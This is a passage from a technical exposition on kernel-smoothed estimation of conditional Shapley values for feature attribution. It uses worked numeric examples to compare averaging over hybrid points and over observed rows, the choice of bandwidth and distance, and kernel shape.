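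The baseline method also fills in the same values no matter how far they are from the explained district, whereas a kernel gives distant rows little weight. With a small bandwidth, most of the hybrid points that get substantial weight lie close to real data.

The more tightly the features are linked, the smaller the bandwidth must be. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.99, and a row differs from the explained point by 0.3 on the known feature. The hybrid point's second feature is then typically about 0.3 away from its mean among real inputs with the explained point's first value. The standard deviation among those inputs is only 0.14, so the error is about two standard deviations. Even smaller differences can violate logical constraints. For example, hospital records may include both the minimum and the mean of a patient's blood oxygen readings. If the explained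 patient's minimum is 95% and a neighbouring patient has a minimum of 94% and a mean of 94.5%, the hybrid patient has a mean below the minimum.

### Five rows, worked both ways

An example shows how the two kinds of averaging lead to different attributions. The model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, the explained point is $(3, 4)$, and the data are the five rows $(1,1)$, $(2,3)$, $(3,2)$, $(4,5)$ and $(5,4)$. The prediction is 7 and the mean output over the rows is 6, so the two features' attributions must sum to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses the plain difference between values as the distance, sets the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth to 1, and includes every row in the average.

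When feature 1 is known, the rows lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 units from $x^\ast_1 = 3$. When feature 2 is known, they lie 3, 1, 2, 1 and 0 units from $x^\ast_2 = 4$. These distances give the following weights:

| Row | Output on the row | Weight, feature 1 known | Output on $(3, x_2)$ | Weight, feature 2 known | Output on $(x_1, 4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.135 | 4 | 0.011 | 5 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 0.607 | 6 | 0.607 | 6 |
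| (3, 2) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.135 | 7 |
| (4, 5) | 9 | 0.607 | 8 | 0.607 | 8 |
| (5, 4) | 9 | 0.135 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Total weight | | 2.484 | | 2.360 | |

For hybrid-point averaging with feature 2 known, the weighted sum of the last column is 18.494, and dividing by 2.360 gives $\hat v(2) = 7.838$. The same calculation with feature 1 known gives $\hat v(1) = 14.980/2.484 = 6.031$. With $v(\varnothing) = 6$ and $v(1,2) = 7$, the two-feature formula gives

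$$\hat\phi_1 = \tfrac12(6.031 - 6) + \tfrac12(7 - 7.838) = -0.40$$

$$\hat\phi_2 = \tfrac12(7.838 - 6) + \tfrac12(7 - 6.031) = 1.40$$

Feature 1 gets a negative share even though its value of 3 is exactly average. Rows with $x_2$ near 4 also tend to have a high $x_1$, with a weighted average of 3.84, so learning that $x_1$ is only 3 lowers the expected prediction.

Observed-row averaging uses the same weights with the outputs in the second column. It gives $\hat v(1) = 6.031$ again, but $\hat v(2) = 18.190/2.360 = 7.709$, and the shares are

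$$\hat\phi_1 = \tfrac12(6.031 - 6) + \tfrac12(7 - 7.709) = -0.34, \qquad \hat\phi_2 = 1.34$$

For a linear model, the two estimates of $v(S)$ differ by a simple amount:

$$\hat v_{\text{observed}}(S) - \hat v_{\text{hybrid}}(S) = \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j\,(\tilde x_j - x^\ast_j)$$

where $\tilde x_j$ is the neighbours' weighted average of feature $j$. With feature 1 known, the rows are spread evenly around 3, so their average is exactly 3 and the estimates agree. With feature 2 known, more of the rows lie below 4 than above it. Their weighted average is 3.87, and the observed-row estimate is too low by the missing 0.13.

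The other estimators described so far give quite different answers on the same five rows:

| Estimator | $\hat v(1)$ | $\hat v(2)$ | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 5 | 9 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hybrid-point averaging | 6.03 | 7.84 | −0.40 | 1.40 |
| Observed-row averaging | 6.03 | 7.71 | −0.34 | 1.34 |
| Marginal version | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Exact matching finds one row for each feature, $(3,2)$ and $(5,4)$, and uses that row's output as the estimate. The marginal version takes the unweighted average of the hybrid outputs. None of these answers can be checked, because the five rows come from no stated distribution. If they came from a normal distribution with the sample's means, variances and correlation (0.8), the true conditional shares would be −0.4 and 1.4.

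The method of Aas and colleagues would change these numbers in two ways. With $\eta = 0.9$, the program would keep only three rows when feature 2 is known, and the hybrid-point estimate of $v(2)$ would rise from 7.84 to 7.90. The method also measures distance in standard deviations, which are 1.58 for both features here, so a plain bandwidth of 1 corresponds to $\sigma = 0.63$. At the package's default $\sigma$ of 0.1, a row one unit away would get a weight of $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, and the result would be the same as exact matching.

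### What happens when the bandwidth is very large

As $\sigma$ grows, $D_S^2/(2\sigma^2)$ goes to zero for every row, so every weight approaches 1. Hybrid-point averaging with all rows then becomes a plain average:

$$\hat v(S) \to \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n f\bigl(x^\ast_S,\, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

This is the usual estimate of the marginal value function, so the attributions approach marginal Shapley values. Aas and colleagues note that their method approaches the original KernelSHAP in this way. The limit is exact only if the method keeps every row. With $\eta = 0.9$ and nearly equal weights, it keeps just over 90% of the rows, those nearest the explained point, so the marginal average leaves out about the furthest tenth of the data, however large $\sigma$ becomes.

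For observed rows, the same argument gives $\hat v(S) \to \bar f$, the model's mean output over the whole dataset, because nothing in the average depends on $S$ once the weights are equal. For the full coalition $D$, the set of all features, averaging over hybrid points gives $f(x^\ast)$ automatically, since replacing all of a row's features turns it into $x^\ast$. An average over observed rows does not have this property, so a program has to set $v(D) = f(x^\ast)$ directly if the shares are to add up to the whole gap.

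With that value fixed and all the others at $\bar f$, a feature changes the value only when it is the last to become known. The coalition of all the other features has weight $(d-1)!\,0!/d! = 1/d$ in the Shapley formula, so

$$\hat\phi_j \to \frac{f(x^\ast) - \bar f}{d}$$

Exact matching produces the same equal split when all the explained point's values are unique, but it gives the whole gap to the first feature in each order. Here the last feature gets the whole gap, because the estimate doesn't change until that feature is added.

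For the five rows, both methods are near their limits at a bandwidth of 5. Hybrid-point averaging gives −0.03 and 1.03, close to the marginal shares of 0 and 1. Observed-row averaging gives 0.43 and 0.57, approaching an equal split of 0.5 each.

If a program smooths the full coalition as well, the shares no longer have to add up to $f(x^\ast) - \bar f$. In the cohort method of Mase and colleagues, the full coalition's value is the mean output over rows similar to the explained point on every feature, which equals the prediction if no other row qualifies. In the five-row example, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 would give 6.99 instead of 7. At a very large bandwidth, the value would tend to $\bar f$ like those of the other coalitions, and every share would go to zero. This error would be visible in the total, whereas an equal split would still add up to $f(x^\ast) - \bar f$.

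Too large a bandwidth therefore does less damage with hybrid points. As the bandwidth grows without limit, hybrid points give features the model doesn't use a share of zero, which is the correct marginal answer even if the user wanted the conditional one, whereas observed rows give them as much as the features the model uses.

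## How does the bandwidth change the attributions?

In practice, the bandwidth lies between the extremes of exact matching and a plain average over all rows. Smoothing causes errors in the estimates of $v(S)$, and the Shapley formula combines these into errors in the attributions in the same way for every estimator.

### From errors in v(S) to errors in the shares

Let $e(S) = \hat v(S) - v(S)$ be the error in the estimate for coalition $S$. The Shapley formula is linear, so the error in feature $j$'s share is

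$$\hat\phi_j - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[e(S \cup \{j\}) - e(S)\bigr]$$

The weights in this sum add up to 1, so the error in $\phi_j$ is a weighted average of the errors for coalitions that contain $j$, minus a weighted average of the errors for coalitions that lack it. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the attributions would be exactly right. In the worst case, every estimate with $j$ is too high by $\varepsilon$ and every estimate without $j$ is too low by $\varepsilon$, which makes $\phi_j$ wrong by $2\varepsilon$. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which applies Shapley values to a different problem, proves the same bound and adds a term for the error from sampling coalitions.

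Smoothing can't quite reach this limit, because two of the coalitions don't need it. The full coalition's value is the prediction itself, and the empty coalition's is a plain average over many rows. Each has a weight of $1/d$, so if both are exact,

$$|\hat\phi_j - \phi_j| \le 2\left(1 - \frac1d\right)\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest error among the other coalitions. The limit is $\varepsilon$ with two features and $1.8\varepsilon$ with ten. The errors also sum to zero across features, because the shares still add up to the right total. If the estimate of $v(\varnothing)$ is itself too high by some amount, every feature's share falls by $1/d$ of that amount.

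An error $e$ in a single coalition of $s$ of the $d$ features shifts a total credit of $e/\binom{d}{s}$ from the features outside the coalition to the features inside it. With ten features, an error in the coalition of age alone moves $e/10$ to age and takes $e/90$ from each of the other nine features. An error in one coalition of five features moves only $e/252$, but there are 252 such coalitions, so each coalition size has the same total weight. Five of the nine sizes that need estimating have at least five known features, and few rows are close to the explained point on that many features.

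How much the errors cancel depends on their pattern. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) uses Shapley values to divide a team's success among its members. It shows that the sum of squared errors in the Shapley values is at most $2/d$ times the sum of squared errors in $v$, and that some patterns of error reach this limit. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives the same factor. The limit is weak when there are many features, because the sum of squared errors in $v$ runs over $2^d$ coalitions. However, Yan and colleagues show that if all error patterns of a given total size are equally likely, the expected sum of squared errors in the Shapley values is at most $6/d$ times the *average* squared error per coalition.

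Suppose there are ten features and the estimates for the 1,022 coalitions have independent errors with standard deviation $\tau$. Summing the squared weights shows that the error in each share has a standard deviation of about $0.16\tau$, less than a tenth of the worst case. Real errors cancel less because the estimates for different coalitions reuse the same rows, and smoothing often pushes many of them in the same direction.

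### Observation bias and structural bias

Zhao and colleagues split the attribution error into two parts. Let $\hat v_n$ be the estimate from $n$ rows, and $\hat v_\infty$ the value that it would approach with unlimited data. Then

$$\phi(\hat v_n) - \phi(v) = \underbrace{\phi(\hat v_n) - \phi(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{\phi(\hat v_\infty) - \phi(v)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

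Observation bias is the error that comes from having finitely many rows. It includes random error, although "bias" in statistics usually means systematic error. Structural bias would remain even with unlimited data, because the estimator smooths too much or relies on a false assumption. For a kernel estimator, separating the two makes sense only if the bandwidth stays fixed as the number of rows $n$ grows, because structural bias disappears if the bandwidth shrinks to zero at a suitable rate.

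Zhao and colleagues call an attribution over-informative if its observation bias is large, and under-informative if its structural bias is large. An over-informative attribution tends to credit features that carry no information about the prediction, as in their example of the outlier at (5, 1). An under-informative one tends to leave out information that one feature gives about another. They argue that too small a bandwidth makes attributions over-informative and too large a bandwidth makes them under-informative, though their experiments don't include a kernel estimator. Aas and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of bias and variance, where a small $\sigma$ gives low bias and high variance, and a large $\sigma$ the reverse.

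### Unlimited data and normal features

Structural bias has an exact formula in the two-feature example from the first section, where $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ and the features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The formula assumes unlimited data and an estimator that uses a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $h$. In the formula, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the feature values of the point being explained.

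When feature 1 is known, the kernel weights the rows by $e^{-(u - x_1)^2/(2h^2)}$, where $u$ is a row's value of feature 1. The values $u$ themselves have a density proportional to $e^{-u^2/2}$. Multiplying the two gives another normal distribution, with mean $ax_1$ and variance $1 - a$, where

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + h^2}$$

The neighbours' average value of feature 1 is therefore $ax_1$, which is closer to zero than $x_1$ because more rows lie on the side towards the centre. Their average value of feature 2 is $\rho$ times that, or $a\rho x_1$, when it should be $\rho x_1$. Hybrid-point averaging keeps feature 1 at $x_1$ and takes feature 2 from the neighbours, so

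$$\hat v(1) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 a\rho x_1, \qquad \hat v(2) = \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_1 a\rho x_2$$

and the two-feature formula gives

$$\hat\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac12 a\rho\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

This is the correct conditional share for a correlation of $a\rho$ instead of $\rho$. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* warns that including less similar rows breaks the dependence between features, and here $a$ is the fraction of the correlation that survives:

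| Bandwidth $h$ | $a$ | A correlation of 0.8 acts like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 |

At $h = 0.1$ the loss is negligible. At $h = 1$, the shares are exactly halfway between the conditional and the marginal ones.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect of losing correlation with two mean-zero features that measure the same quantity in different units, so that $x_1 = 2x_2$. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$ on real inputs. At the point (2, 1), the prediction is 21 and the correct conditional shares are 10.5 each. Marginal attribution gives 20 and 1 for the first model, but 2 and 19 for the second. If the features are normal and the kernel measures distance in standard deviations, the formula also applies to smoothing. At $h = 0.5$, hybrid-point averaging gives 12.4 and 8.6 for the first model, and 8.8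 and 12.2 for the second. Even with unlimited data, which feature seems more important still depends on how the model is written.

For more than two normal features, the method of Aas and colleagues has a similar formula. Their kernel uses the Mahalanobis distance divided by $\sqrt{|S|}$, so when it averages over all rows, the neighbours' mean on the known features is $a_S x^\ast_S$, with

$$a_S = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2 |S|}$$

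This holds for any correlations among the features. With one known feature, $\sigma$ equals $h$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, $a_S$ falls from 0.99 with one known feature to 0.92 with nine, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ it falls from 0.8 to 0.31. The same $\sigma$ thus causes much more structural bias in large coalitions than in small ones.

### Credit for an irrelevant feature

Observed-row averaging goes wrong differently, because it also takes the known feature from the neighbours. In the two-feature example, both estimates are too small by the factor $a$:

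$$\hat v(1) = a\,v(1), \qquad \hat v(2) = a\,v(2)$$

The program still sets $v(1,2)$ to the prediction itself, so the two-feature formula gives

$$\hat\phi_j = a\,\phi_j + (1-a)\,\tfrac12 f(x^\ast)$$

Each share is a mixture of the correct conditional share and an equal split of the prediction. The next table compares the two methods for $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with $\rho = 0.8$, at the point (1, −1), where the prediction is 1:

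| Bandwidth $h$ | Hybrid-point shares | Observed-row shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 3.2 and −2.2 | 3.2 and −2.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.19 and −2.19 | 3.17 and −2.17 |
| 0.5 | 2.96 and −1.96 | 2.66 and −1.66 |
| 1 | 2.6 and −1.6 | 1.85 and −0.85 |
| ∞ | 2 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The most troubling case is a feature that has nothing to do with the prediction. Take $f = x_1$ with independent features, so that feature 2 should get nothing under either the conditional or the marginal definition. Observed-row averaging gives $\hat v(1) = ax_1$ and $\hat v(2) = 0$. When feature 1 becomes known first, the estimate rises only to $ax_1$, and the remaining $(1-a)x_1$ appears when feature 2 joins. Feature 2 gets the credit for it in half of the orders:

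$$\hat\phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-a)\,x_1$$

The uninformative feature's credit is $0.1x_1$ at $h = 0.5$ and $0.25x_1$ at $h = 1$. Hybrid-point averaging gives it zero credit at every bandwidth. More data would not remove the credit that smoothing adds, so this is structural bias, although Zhao and colleagues associate credit for uninformative features with observation bias. A user who sees such credit therefore cannot tell from it alone whether the bandwidth is too small or too large.

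The false credit arises because the program smooths $v(1)$ but not $v(1,2)$. The cohort method of Mase and colleagues smooths both. If the features are independent, narrowing the group of similar rows by feature 2 leaves the average of feature 1 unchanged, so feature 2 gets no credit on average. But if a Gaussian kernel replaced their fixed-width rule, feature 1 would get only $ax_1$, and neither feature would be credited with the remaining $(1-a)x_1$.

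Exact conditional attributions are the same for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, as Lin and colleagues point out. One advantage of averaging over observed rows is that it keeps this property at any bandwidth, because it runs the model only on real rows and the explained point. For both of Zhao and colleagues' ways of writing $21x_2$, it gives attributions of 10.5 and 10.5. This is partly luck, because the method errs towards an equal split, which is the right answer here.

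### How many rows the average really uses

A smaller bandwidth reduces all these structural errors but relies on fewer rows. Counting rows is harder with a kernel than with exact matching, because every row has some weight. The usual measure is the effective number of rows,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If $m$ rows have equal weight and the rest have none, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $m$. The random error of a weighted average is roughly the standard deviation of the neighbours' outputs divided by $\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$.

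For one known feature with density $p$, suppose that the bandwidth is small enough for $p$ to be nearly constant across the neighbourhood. Integrating the Gaussian kernel and its square gives

$$\sum_i w_i \approx n\,p(x^\ast)\sqrt{2\pi}\,h, \qquad \sum_i w_i^2 \approx n\,p(x^\ast)\sqrt{\pi}\,h$$

and therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,p(x^\ast)\,2\sqrt{\pi}\,h$$

Aas and colleagues trained their simulated models on 2,000 rows, and one of their bandwidths was 0.1. For one known feature with a standard normal distribution, this gives about 283 effective rows at the centre, 172 at one standard deviation, 38 at two and 3 at three. If the features are independent and $h$ stays the same, each further known feature multiplies the number of effective rows at the centre by about 0.14, so two known features leave about 40 and three leave about 6.

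The best bandwidth therefore differs from point to point. The table gives the approximate errors in $\hat v(1)$ at the centre and far from it for the earlier example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with $\rho = 0.8$, using 2,000 rows and hybrid-point averaging. The figures come from exact normal integrals because the density varies across the wider neighbourhoods.

| Bandwidth $h$ | Random error at $x_1 = 0$ | Structural error at $x_1 = 0$ | Random error at $x_1 = 3$ | Structural error at $x_1 = 3$ |
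|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.48 |

The widest of the three bandwidths is best at the centre but worst at $x_1 = 3$, where 0.2 gives the smallest total error. Even with a bandwidth of 0.2, the typical error at $x_1 = 3$ is at least six times that at the centre with any of the three bandwidths.

Averaging over many explained points avoids some of this difficulty. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, derives confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a whole dataset. Gnasso notes that a similar analysis for a single point would need a kernel around that point, and that with realistic amounts of data the intervals would contain the true value less often than they should.

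### Where smoothing distorts most

A short approximation shows what makes structural bias large. For one known feature, let $G(u)$ be the average output that the estimator would find if all its neighbours had the value $u$. The correct answer is $G(x^\ast)$, but smoothing averages $G$ over the neighbourhood. Expanding $G$ around $x^\ast$ gives

$$\text{structural error in } \hat v \approx G'(x^\ast)\,m_1 + \tfrac12 G''(x^\ast)\,m_2$$

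where $m_1$ is the neighbours' average offset from $x^\ast$ and $m_2$ is their average squared offset. The error is large if $G$ is steep and the neighbours lie mostly on one side, or if $G$ curves sharply within the bandwidth.

Strong dependence between features makes $G$ steep for hybrid points, because the unknown features then change quickly with the known one. Smoothing does the most harm when large effects nearly cancel, as often happens in regressions on correlated features. Suppose $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ and $\rho = 0.99$. At the point (1, 1), the prediction is 0 and the correct conditional shares are 0.1 and −0.1. Hybrid-point averaging doubles these to 0.2 and −0.2 at $h = 0.1$, and gives 2.08 and −2.08 at $h = 0.5$. Observed-row averaging gives 0.08 and −0.08 at $h = 0.5$, because the large effects also cancel in real rows.

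Lin and colleagues provide a more general way to measure this danger. They use the total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap at all. Assume that this distance, between the unknown features' distributions at two values of the known features, is at most $M$ times the distance between those values. If the model's output always lies between $-B$ and $B$, then replacing one distribution with the other changes a hybrid-point average by at most $2BM$ times the distance between the values. The structural error in $\hat v(S)$ is therefore at most $2BM$ times the neighbours' average distance from the explained point. For normal features they derive

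$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inverse covariance matrix. For two standard normal features, $M$ is 0 at $\rho = 0$, about 1.05 at $\rho = 0.8$ and about 5 at $\rho = 0.99$. Lin and colleagues studied how attributions respond to small changes in the explained point, and they describe their bounds as often far too cautious. But the actual distances also rise steeply. For a neighbour 0.3 away on the known feature, the total variation distance is 0.16 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.71 at $\rho = 0.99$.

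Strong dependence also helps, because the known features leave less uncertainty about the unknown ones. In the two-feature example, the variance of the unknown feature given the known one is $1 - \rho^2$, which falls from 1 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.19 at $\rho = 0.9$. With less random error to average away, the estimator can use a smaller bandwidth. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, found that estimators which fit a separate regression for each coalition became more accurate as correlation increased. Strong dependence is therefore a problem for a kernel that stays too wide, but not necessarily for estimation in general.

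Curvature causes errors even at the centre of the data, where a linear model has none. Let $f = x_2^2$ with $\rho = 0.8$, and let the explained point be (0, 0). Knowing that $x_1 = 0$ makes a value of $x_2$ near zero more likely, so $v(1)$ is 0.36, compared with a mean output of 1. The neighbours have a wider spread of $x_2$ than points with $x_1$ exactly 0, so hybrid-point averaging gives 0.49 at $h = 0.5$, which shrinks feature 1's share from −0.32 to −0.26.

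Decision trees are an extreme case because their outputs change in sudden steps. Suppose that $f$ is 1 if $x_1 > 0$ and 0 otherwise, and that feature 2 is independent of feature 1. At $x_1 = 0.05$, the correct shares are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. With a bandwidth of 0.1, about 31% of the weight lies on the wrong side of the step, and observed-row averaging gives feature 2 a share of about 0.15. A much smaller bandwidth would fix this point, but the shares would still be wrong at points even closer to the step. Hybrid-point averaging avoids this error here because it keeps $x_1$ at 0.05 in every model run.

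In sparse regions, there may be no bandwidth that works well. In Zhao and colleagues' example with an outlier at (5, 1), $f = 10x_2$, so feature 1 should get nothing, but exact matching gave it 5. With a Gaussian kernel and hybrid points, feature 1 still gets about 5 at $h = 0.5$ and about 4.4 at $h = 1$, because the other 99 rows are so far away that the outlier keeps most of the weight. The attribution falls to about 0.6 only at $h = 2$, but there $a$ is 0.2, so four fifths of any correlation elsewhere in the data would disappear. Removing the outlier from the rows would not help at small bandwidths, since the estimate would then depend almost entirely on the nearest remaining row.

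Simulations also show larger errors far from the centre of the training data. *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (Olsen, 2023) compared many estimators with the true conditional Shapley values at 250 test points, using 1,000 training rows with eight correlated normal features. The largest errors occurred at the points furthest from the centre, and all the methods were less accurate at these points. This is partly because predictions far from the average have Shapley values that are larger in magnitude, which leaves room for larger errors. In the three cases Olsen plotted in detail, most methods still identified the most important features.

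A sharp edge in the data creates structural bias even with plenty of rows. Suppose people can drive from age 18 and drivers' ages are evenly spread above that. A 40-year-old's younger and older neighbours balance, but an 18-year-old has only older neighbours, and with a bandwidth of five years their average age is nearly 22. Observed-row averaging then estimates the crash risk of drivers about four years older. Hybrid-point averaging sets everyone's age to 18 but keeps the older neighbours' driving experience, so it includes 18-year-olds who have been driving for four years.

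When data form separate clusters, a bandwidth that looks narrow can be wide relative to each cluster. Aas and colleagues tested a mixture of two normal clusters in which each feature had a standard deviation of 1 within a cluster. At the largest separation, the centres were at 10 and −10 on the first feature, giving it an overall standard deviation of about 10. Their distance measure uses the overall figure, so when this feature is known, $\sigma = 0.1$ amounts to a bandwidth of one standard deviation within the cluster and removes half of the correlation there instead of 1%. At $\sigma = 1$, the estimate for a point at the centre of one cluster would take about 12% of its weight from the other cluster, which would move the expected value of the second feature from −5 to about −3.8.

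Even so, the kernel methods were more accurate than the methods that assumed a normal distribution or a normal pattern of dependence, especially when the clusters were far apart. At the smaller bandwidths, nearly all the neighbours come from the right cluster, whereas a single normal distribution spans both clusters. The test was also an easy one for the kernel methods, because the correlation within each cluster was only 0.2, and halving a correlation that weak changes the attributions little. The same bandwidth would cause larger errors if the features within each cluster were strongly correlated.

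## How should closeness between data points be measured?

A bandwidth is meaningful only for a given distance measure. Defining a smoothing kernel means choosing a distance between rows, a function that turns distances into weights, and whether the bandwidth stays the same everywhere or grows where data are sparse. The shape of the weighting function usually matters least. Some estimators use a list of tolerances or a decision tree, rather than a distance formula, to decide which rows are similar.

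### Three distances, three nearest neighbours

Suppose the known features are systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and the patient whose prediction is being explained has the average value of each, 120 and 80. The standard deviations are 20 and 10, and the correlation is 0.8. The table gives the distances from this patient to three others, with the nearest in bold.

| Patient | Readings | Raw distance | Standardised distance | Mahalanobis distance |
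|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 and 88 | **8.0** | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| B | 130 and 76 | 10.8 | **0.64** | 1.42 |
| C | 134 and 87 | 15.7 | 0.99 | **0.74** |

The raw distance depends on the units. If the hospital recorded systolic pressure in centimetres of mercury instead of millimetres, B would be nearest. The standardised distance avoids this by dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation. The Mahalanobis distance, which Aas and colleagues use, also accounts for the correlation between the readings. This makes C, who is high on both, closer than B, who is high on one and low on the other.

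The best neighbour depends on how the unknown features relate to the two readings. If they depend on the gap between the readings, which is 40 for the explained patient, C is the best match with 47 and B is the worst with 54. If they depend on the sum, which is 200 for the explained patient, B is the best match with 206 and C is the worst with 221. None of the three distances uses information about the unknown features or the model, so none is best in general.

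All three also change under a non-linear rescaling of a feature, such as taking the logarithm of income. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that exact conditional Shapley values don't change under any smooth, reversible transformation of a feature. An estimate based on distances can therefore depend on the scale chosen for a feature, which should make no difference.

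Clusters can distort the Mahalanobis distance more in one direction than another. Suppose half the rows lie around (−5, −5) and half around (5, 5), and that within each cluster both features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.8. Over the whole dataset, the correlation is +0.93 because of the gap between the clusters. If a row lies two within-cluster standard deviations from its cluster's centre along the line joining the clusters, its Mahalanobis distance from the centre is only 0.13. For an equally unusual row in the perpendicular direction, the distance is 2. The kernel would treat the first row as almost identical to the centre, even though it is unusual for its cluster.

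### Categories

A van is no particular distance from a hatchback, and numbering the types of car 1, 2 and 3 would create distances that mean nothing. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature that has $L$ categories with $L$ columns of zeros and ones, or with $L-1$ columns, since the last one is redundant. With $L-1$ columns, the squared Mahalanobis distance between categories $a$ and $b$ is

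$$\frac{1}{p_a} + \frac{1}{p_b}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are their shares of the data. If 50% of drivers have hatchbacks, 40% have estate cars and 10% have vans, the squared distance is 4.5 between a hatchback and an estate car, and 12 between a hatchback and a van. The van is further away only because it is rarer. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the method of Aas and colleagues would give even the estate cars a weight of about $e^{-112}$ when only the type of car is known, which amounts to exact matching.

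One-hot encoding also increases the number of coalitions, from 32 to about 34 million when five features with six categories each become 25 columns. In *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020) ran methods that need this encoding on at most four features, because using more took too long.

Analysts often add up the columns' Shapley values to get a share for the original feature, but the sum is generally wrong. For example, in the model $f = xz$, where $x$ and $z$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, knowing only one feature doesn't change the expected output, so each gets a share of ½ at the point (1, 1). If $z$ is encoded as two columns, one for each of its values, either column reveals $z$. Adding $x$ then determines the output unless $x$ is added first, so its share rises to ⅔. The two columns get ⅙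 each, for a total of ⅓ instead of ½. In a simulation by Amoukou and colleagues with one categorical and three continuous features, the summed share often had the wrong sign. They recommend treating the columns as a single feature, so that the columns are always known or unknown together. This gives the correct shares and reduces the number of coalitions.

### The shape of the kernel

Once distances are settled, the kernel's shape has a surprisingly small effect. Scale the kernel $K$ so that its total area is 1. With one known feature and a small bandwidth, the structural error is proportional to $h^2 \mu_2$, and the variance of the random error is proportional to $R/(nh)$, where

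$$\mu_2 = \int u^2 K(u)\,du, \qquad R = \int K(u)^2\,du$$

The second moment $\mu_2$ measures how far away the kernel's weight lies on average. The squared norm $R$ is large if the kernel concentrates its weight on few rows. A box kernel, which weights all rows within a distance of $h$ equally, has $\mu_2 = 1/3$ and $R = 1/2$. A Gaussian kernel has $\mu_2 = 1$ and $R = 1/(2\sqrt{\pi}) \approx 0.282$.

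At the same $h$, the Gaussian kernel therefore has three times the structural error of the box, but only because it gives more weight to distant points. For a fair comparison, the box must be $\sqrt{3}$ times as wide, which makes the structural errors equal. The variances are then proportional to 0.289 for the box and 0.282 for the Gaussian, a difference of about 2%. The best kernel without negative weights, a parabola, improves on the Gaussian by only 5%. By contrast, doubling the width of any of these kernels quadruples the structural error and halves the variance.

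The difference between kernel shapes grows with the number of known features but remains small. With nine known features and one kernel per feature, the box has 23% more variance than the Gaussian, whereas doubling the width would divide the variance by about 500. The conversion also helps in comparing studies. The tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations that Sundararajan and Najmi tried on the diabetes data correspond to Gaussian bandwidths of about 0.06 and 0.12.

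The kernel's shape matters more where data are sparse, because a box may contain no rows and so give no estimate, whereas a Gaussian kernel always gives one, even if it is unreliable. A box also makes the attributions jump when a small change in the explained point moves a row into or out of the box.

### A fixed number of neighbours

A fixed bandwidth finds many neighbours in dense regions and few in sparse ones. A nearest-neighbour estimator instead fixes the number of neighbours and lets the width vary. For example, suppose the data has 2,000 rows of a standard normal feature and the estimator averages over the 50 nearest. When the explained point is at the centre, all 50 lie within 0.03 of it. When it is at 3, they lie up to 1.04 away, and their average feature value is only 2.33 because nearly all of them are on the side towards the centre.

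The random error is then about as small at 3 as at the centre, but the structural error is much larger. In the earlier example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, hybrid-point averaging over these 50 neighbours estimates $v(1)$ at $x_1 = 3$ with a structural error of −0.53 and a random error of about 0.09. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 had a structural error of only −0.09 there, but a random error of 0.22. Adapting the width to the density helps most where a fixed width would include almost no neighbours.

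Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, use nearest neighbours to estimate Shapley effects, which divide the variance of a model's output over a dataset among the features, rather than dividing a single prediction. This requires, for each coalition, the average variance left in the output once the known features are fixed. Their main estimator picks a row at random, finds the three nearest rows on the known features (counting the row itself) and computes the variance of the model's outputs over these three. It then averages this variance over many randomly chosen rows. The estimator has one version for hybrid points and another for observed rows.

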